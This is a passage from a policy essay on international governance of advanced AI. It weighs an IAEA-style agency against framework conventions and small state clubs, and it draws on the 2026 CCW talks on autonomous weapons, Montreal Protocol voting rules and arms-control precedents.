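Critics of the nuclear comparison point out that nuclear material is scarce and radioactive and has few civilian uses, whereas companies sell AI chips by the million for ordinary business. The same chips can train a dangerous model or a harmless one. Missing plutonium has to be stored somewhere, but a thief can copy a model's weights any number of times. A fixed threshold of computing power would also miss a growing number of dangerous systems as training became more efficient.

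These differences weaken the case for controlling AI by counting chips, but they do not remove it. The largest training runs still need huge data centres, which are hard to hide, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Inspections could work for the leading developers for some years, but would work much less well against those who reach the same capabilities later and more cheaply.

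The IAEA is a less encouraging precedent politically. The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the five nuclear powers it recognises from compulsory safeguards, and they open only the civilian facilities they choose to inspection. An AI agency would have to inspect the leading powers first, because they have the most capable systems. Nothing in the IAEA's record shows that the United States and China would accept such inspections.

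Governments would also be giving an agency powers that few of their own institutions have. Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction in their sample outside the EU that imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI in those countries have the power to act on their findings.

An agency of this kind would need its own treaty, which exposes it to the same delays as a convention. Cihon and colleagues expect negotiations to be especially slow when a few states have much larger stakes in a technology than the rest, or when companies know far more about it than governments do. Both are true of AI. They cite world trade talks as an example of how having more parties adds to the delay. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 per cent tariff cut, while the round that began in 1986 took 125 parties 91 months to agree on a 38 per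 cent cut.

Cihon and colleagues also warn that a central body can be brittle, meaning that it may fail to adapt or may fall under the influence of those it regulates. A single agency gives lobbyists one target. If it failed publicly, governments might lose confidence in better proposals, and if it survived without achieving much, it could block them. The warning applies to any central regime and resembles the one about empty framework conventions that Maas later made with Villalobos. Cihon and colleagues do not reject central bodies, which can coordinate policy and spare poorer states the cost of attending many separate forums. They conclude that the outcome depends on the design, and suggest periodic renegotiation and a structure that states can extend in modules, which a convention with protocols would provide.

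CIGI's plan already includes an agency under its public safety protocol, so its supporters and those who want an IAEA for AI disagree more about which treaty should come first than about whether to have inspectors. The nuclear precedent does not show that the agency should come first. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953 and it began work in 1957, but it had no general right to inspect its members' nuclear programmes. The duty to accept safeguards on all nuclear material came with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970. After Iraq's hidden weapons programme was discovered in 1991, the agency needed another agreement, the Additional Protocol, to give inspectors wider access to undeclared sites.

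States could follow the same order for AI, with an agency that first develops tests and trains inspectors and later gains compulsory powers. It would then have experienced staff if an accident made governments willing to act. Until then, it would depend on developers' cooperation, as national evaluation bodies mostly do now. If the leading powers were ready to accept compulsory inspections at the outset, they could put them in a hybrid convention just as well as in an agency's founding treaty.

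## The objection that consensus lets unwilling states block action, and small clubs as a remedy

The parties to a framework convention usually decide by consensus, so an unwilling state can block a protocol, or threaten to block it until the others weaken the text. Critics of a convention on AI expect the states with the most to lose from strict rules to do both. They prefer a minilateral club, a small group of states that agree on rules without waiting for the rest.

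The main evidence for this objection comes from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. States adopted it in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive injury or harm civilians indiscriminately. It is a framework convention with five protocols, which cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Consensus did not stop the parties from banning blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had begun to use them widely, but the major military powers had little interest in keeping those weapons. They are much more interested in autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention.

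### The talks on autonomous weapons

The parties first discussed these weapons in 2014 and set up a formal expert group in 2016. In December 2021 they told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (CCW, 2022). Two years later they asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (CCW, 2025), without settling whether the instrument would be binding. Russia had objected to the presence of observers at that meeting, and Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, called the new mandate weak.

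By September 2026, more than 70 states had accepted the group's draft text as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The text was not binding, but Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that American and Russian opposition had put even its adoption in doubt. The group eventually adopted a report. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) calls it heavily watered down. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty.

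The Review Conference in Geneva, which opened on 16 November, had to decide whether to start negotiations. Seven states, with no major power leading them, proposed to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, and many more supported a binding protocol by 2028. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument. A Swissinfo report reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) gives a similar figure of nearly 100.

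Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued the talks informally. Løvold describes how the wording then weakened.

| Stage | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
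| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions disappear |

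The conference adopted the last version before dawn on 21 November, and the expert group must report back in 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, supports the main points. It describes a "softened agreement" without a commitment to binding rules, notes that any single country could thwart a deal, and reports activists' charge that Russia and the United States blocked stronger language. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, relays a more direct account from Politico, in which Russia used the consensus rule to block formal negotiations all week. Only Løvold gives the full sequence of drafts, and the account of which words Russia rejected is partly second-hand.

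Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel, like Russia, resisted binding rules. Under consensus, a government that dislikes a proposal can stay quiet while another objects, so the outcome does not show how many states would have voted against a treaty.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward. It is firmer than the 2021 mandate in that the group must now work on an instrument, whereas before it only had to consider possible measures. But any party can still object to whatever the group produces in 2028.

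### The objecting states' reasons

*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) quotes a working paper of 4 November in which the United States proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding instrument. The United States argued that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, that nobody has established that they are inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians. It also argued that governments could update non-binding rules more quickly than a treaty, and that a treaty would create a separate legal regime for the states that ratified it.

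The argument about separate regimes would count against almost any protocol. It also raises the question of why a state would block a protocol it could stay out of. One likely reason is that a treaty affects outsiders too. It can make a weapon less acceptable, complicate joint operations with allies that have joined, and give domestic critics a standard to cite.

Russia (2024) made a similar legal argument in a statement to the convention's parties, saying that existing law applies in full and needs no adaptation. The Russian Foreign Ministry opposes "artificial prohibitions" and artificial deadlines. Russia has also pointed out that states have no agreed definition of these weapons. It considers moving the subject to another forum counterproductive, because the convention decides by consensus and weighs states' defence interests.

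These are reasons to vote against a treaty, and some may be good ones. A ban is hard to draft without a definition, but that is also a reason to negotiate, since states normally settle definitions while they draft. The consensus rule gave Russia's view more weight than the views of nearly 100 states that had heard the same arguments and disagreed.

### Other ways to decide

Supporters of a framework convention reply that consensus is optional, since states can write a voting rule into a new convention. The Montreal Protocol has a strong one. Its parties can adopt decisions called adjustments, which tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers. They must first try to reach consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority is enough. The adjustment then binds every party, including those that voted against it, about six months after formal notice. Adjustments don't need ratification,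 unlike the amendments required to add new chemicals.

In practice the parties have made their adjustments by consensus. The voting rule may still have helped, because a state that knows it can lose a vote gains less by holding out. A similar rule in an AI protocol could let the parties lower a computing threshold as training methods improve, without another round of ratification.

The leading AI powers would probably demand some protection against losing such votes. Montreal's original rule protected the large users of the chemicals by requiring that the two-thirds majority also represent at least half of the parties' total consumption. A rule for AI that weighted votes by computing power would give a veto to any state with more than half of the total, which the United States probably has, and developing countries might reject it for that reason. In 1990 Montreal's parties replaced their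 consumption test with separate majorities of developing and industrialised countries. An AI convention could similarly require a majority of the states with frontier developers and a majority of the rest. If only the United States and China had such developers, each could still block a decision alone, but Russia could not.

States would need to settle the voting rule at the start. The climate convention left it to the first conference of the parties, which could not agree on one, and the parties have worked by consensus ever since. They have sometimes interpreted consensus loosely. In Cancún in 2010, the Mexican chair declared a set of decisions adopted over Bolivia's objection, but a chair is unlikely to override the United States, China or Russia in this way.

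Even under consensus, a state that dislikes a protocol may let others go ahead. The 1985 Sulphur Protocol, under the convention on long-range air pollution, required its members to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993. Britain, Poland and the United States refused to join but did not stop about twenty other states from signing. The protocol entered into force in 1987, and Britain accepted a different sulphur protocol in the 1990s. Russia could have done the same in Geneva.

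When an objector will not stand aside, the majority can move to another forum. Canada did this with landmines in 1996, after the weapons convention tightened its rules on mines without banning them. It invited willing governments to negotiate a ban, and 122 states signed one in December 1997. Norway started a similar process on cluster munitions after the convention's 2006 Review Conference refused to open negotiations, and states adopted a treaty in May 2008. Each process took less than two years.

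In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference that worked by consensus. Five days later, its supporters put the same text to a vote in the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. The states that wanted a protocol on autonomous weapons could now try the same thing, and Løvold argues that they will have to look outside the weapons convention.

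### What a majority can and cannot achieve

To see how much a change of procedure would help with advanced AI, suppose that 126 of a convention's 128 parties want to limit the most capable systems. The two that refuse have the strongest AI.

| Procedure | Result | States bound by the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | The two object and there is no rule | None |
| Opt-in protocol that a majority can adopt | The 126 join and the two stay out | 126 |
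| Majority decision that binds all parties | The rule applies to everyone until the two withdraw | 128, then 126 |

If two of a convention's 128 parties oppose a protocol, consensus lets them stop the other 126 from making a rule even for themselves. Drafters can remove that veto, but the two states could still stay out of the protocol, because a treaty binds only states that consent to it. If those two had 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power, the protocol would bind 98 per cent of the parties but cover at most a fifth of the computing power.

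The value of an agreement without the unwilling states depends on the danger it addresses. Every state that gives up landmines reduces the number of people they injure, so the landmine treaty did a great deal of good without the United States, Russia or China. A protocol on AI-assisted fraud or surveillance might work in the same way. But if the danger is that people lose control of a very capable system, a single developer in a state outside the protocol could cause a catastrophe everywhere, and the members' restraint would only lower the odds.

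States outside a treaty can also weaken members' commitment to it. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the landmine treaty because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined. Governments that had accepted limits on AI would face similar pressure if a rival outside the agreement moved ahead of them.

The 126 could try to make staying out expensive, as the Montreal Protocol did with trade restrictions. Its parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the protocol's entry into force, and they later banned exports to non-parties as well. A non-party could avoid these restrictions by showing that it met the protocol's limits. The measures worked partly because the parties included most of the main producers and customs officers could inspect the goods.

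In the example, a trade ban might hurt the 126 members more than the two outsiders. The members would have some leverage if they included the suppliers of essential equipment, such as the Netherlands, where one company makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. Withholding this equipment would probably slow the outsiders down and might persuade them to negotiate, but it could also push them to build their own supply chains.

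### Starting with a small club

The case for a club is that only a few states have companies that can train the most capable systems, so an agreement among those states could cover most of the danger without the consent of a hundred others. A small group can also negotiate faster and accept more intrusive verification, because each member can see what it gets in return.

The success of a small club depends heavily on which states join. A club of allies is the easiest to form. Since 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands have all restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China, without a global treaty. China responded by restricting its own exports of materials such as gallium and germanium and by investing more in domestic chips. The restrictions may have slowed Chinese developers, but they gave China no reason to accept common safety rules. China could easily see a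 Western safety club that relied on the same controls as a way to preserve an American lead.

This danger underlies Villalobos and Maas's fear of rival Western and Chinese-led regimes. The split they describe is plausible, since China proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with an emphasis on developing countries. Each regime could restrain its own members for a while, but neither could easily verify what the other's developers were doing. A global convention would at least keep both blocs in one conference, perhaps with shared definitions, even if they joined different protocols.

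A club that includes both the United States and China would be far more useful but far harder to form. MIRI's draft treaty proposes such a club, led by the two countries, which would cap the scale of AI training and track chips. Members would withhold AI chips from states that have not joined, and the draft's provision for narrow military strikes extends to those states.

Members have the right to withhold chips, but the legality of strikes is much more doubtful. The UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and two states cannot change that for a third by treaty. The threat of strikes might deter a small country with one suspicious data centre. It would be reckless against a nuclear-armed state, so the plan still depends on the consent of the most important powers. CIGI's core group would face the same problem in keeping computing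 power from outsiders.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposed in 2025, would require less of its members at first. Developers that train models above a computing threshold would have to accept audits of their models, security and risk management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A government that doubts the danger might find this easier to sign than a ban, because it would expect the pause never to happen. The review also treats incentives to join as central to any agreement. But the institutes could pause only developers within their reach, and members would find it hard to sustain a pause while a capable outsider continued development.

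Clubs also face the problem that members can leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. A state that left an AI agreement might need much less time to do what the agreement had prohibited, since it would still have its data centres, staff and existing models. In a club of two, one departure would also end the agreement. A longer notice period would help only if inspectors kept their access during it. Members could add protection by placing some of their chips under joint control from the start.

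### A club inside a convention

Supporters of a framework convention can accept most of the case for clubs and still argue that a club's members could become the first members of a protocol. The Sulphur Protocol started this way. In March 1984 ten governments, later known as the 30 per cent club, met in Ottawa and promised to cut their sulphur emissions by 30 per cent. The protocol made that promise a binding duty sixteen months later. Starting with a club is also consistent with the doubts of Downs, Danish and Barsoom about regimes that begin with many members and modest duties.

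Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, found that countries that ratified the 1985 Helsinki Protocol cut their sulfur emissions substantially, but that the protocol itself had no discernible effect. Most of the governments that joined would have made the cuts anyway. An AI protocol that began with the most willing states could have the same result, especially if few of them had frontier developers.

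For the reply to work, the convention must let a group of states adopt a protocol over the objections of others, which the CCW does not. A new convention could let twenty parties, for example, adopt a protocol among themselves if it imposed no duties on the others and they could join later. The leading AI powers might resist such a clause for the same reason the United States and Russia resisted negotiations in Geneva, but they would have to object before the convention existed, when other states could still go ahead without them.

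The United States and China could also negotiate first and bring the result to a wider group later, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The two rivals settled the hardest question between themselves, then presented identical drafts to an eighteen-nation disarmament conference in Geneva in August 1967. Other governments pressed for and obtained stronger provisions on access to civilian nuclear technology and on disarmament before the treaty opened for signature in July 1968.
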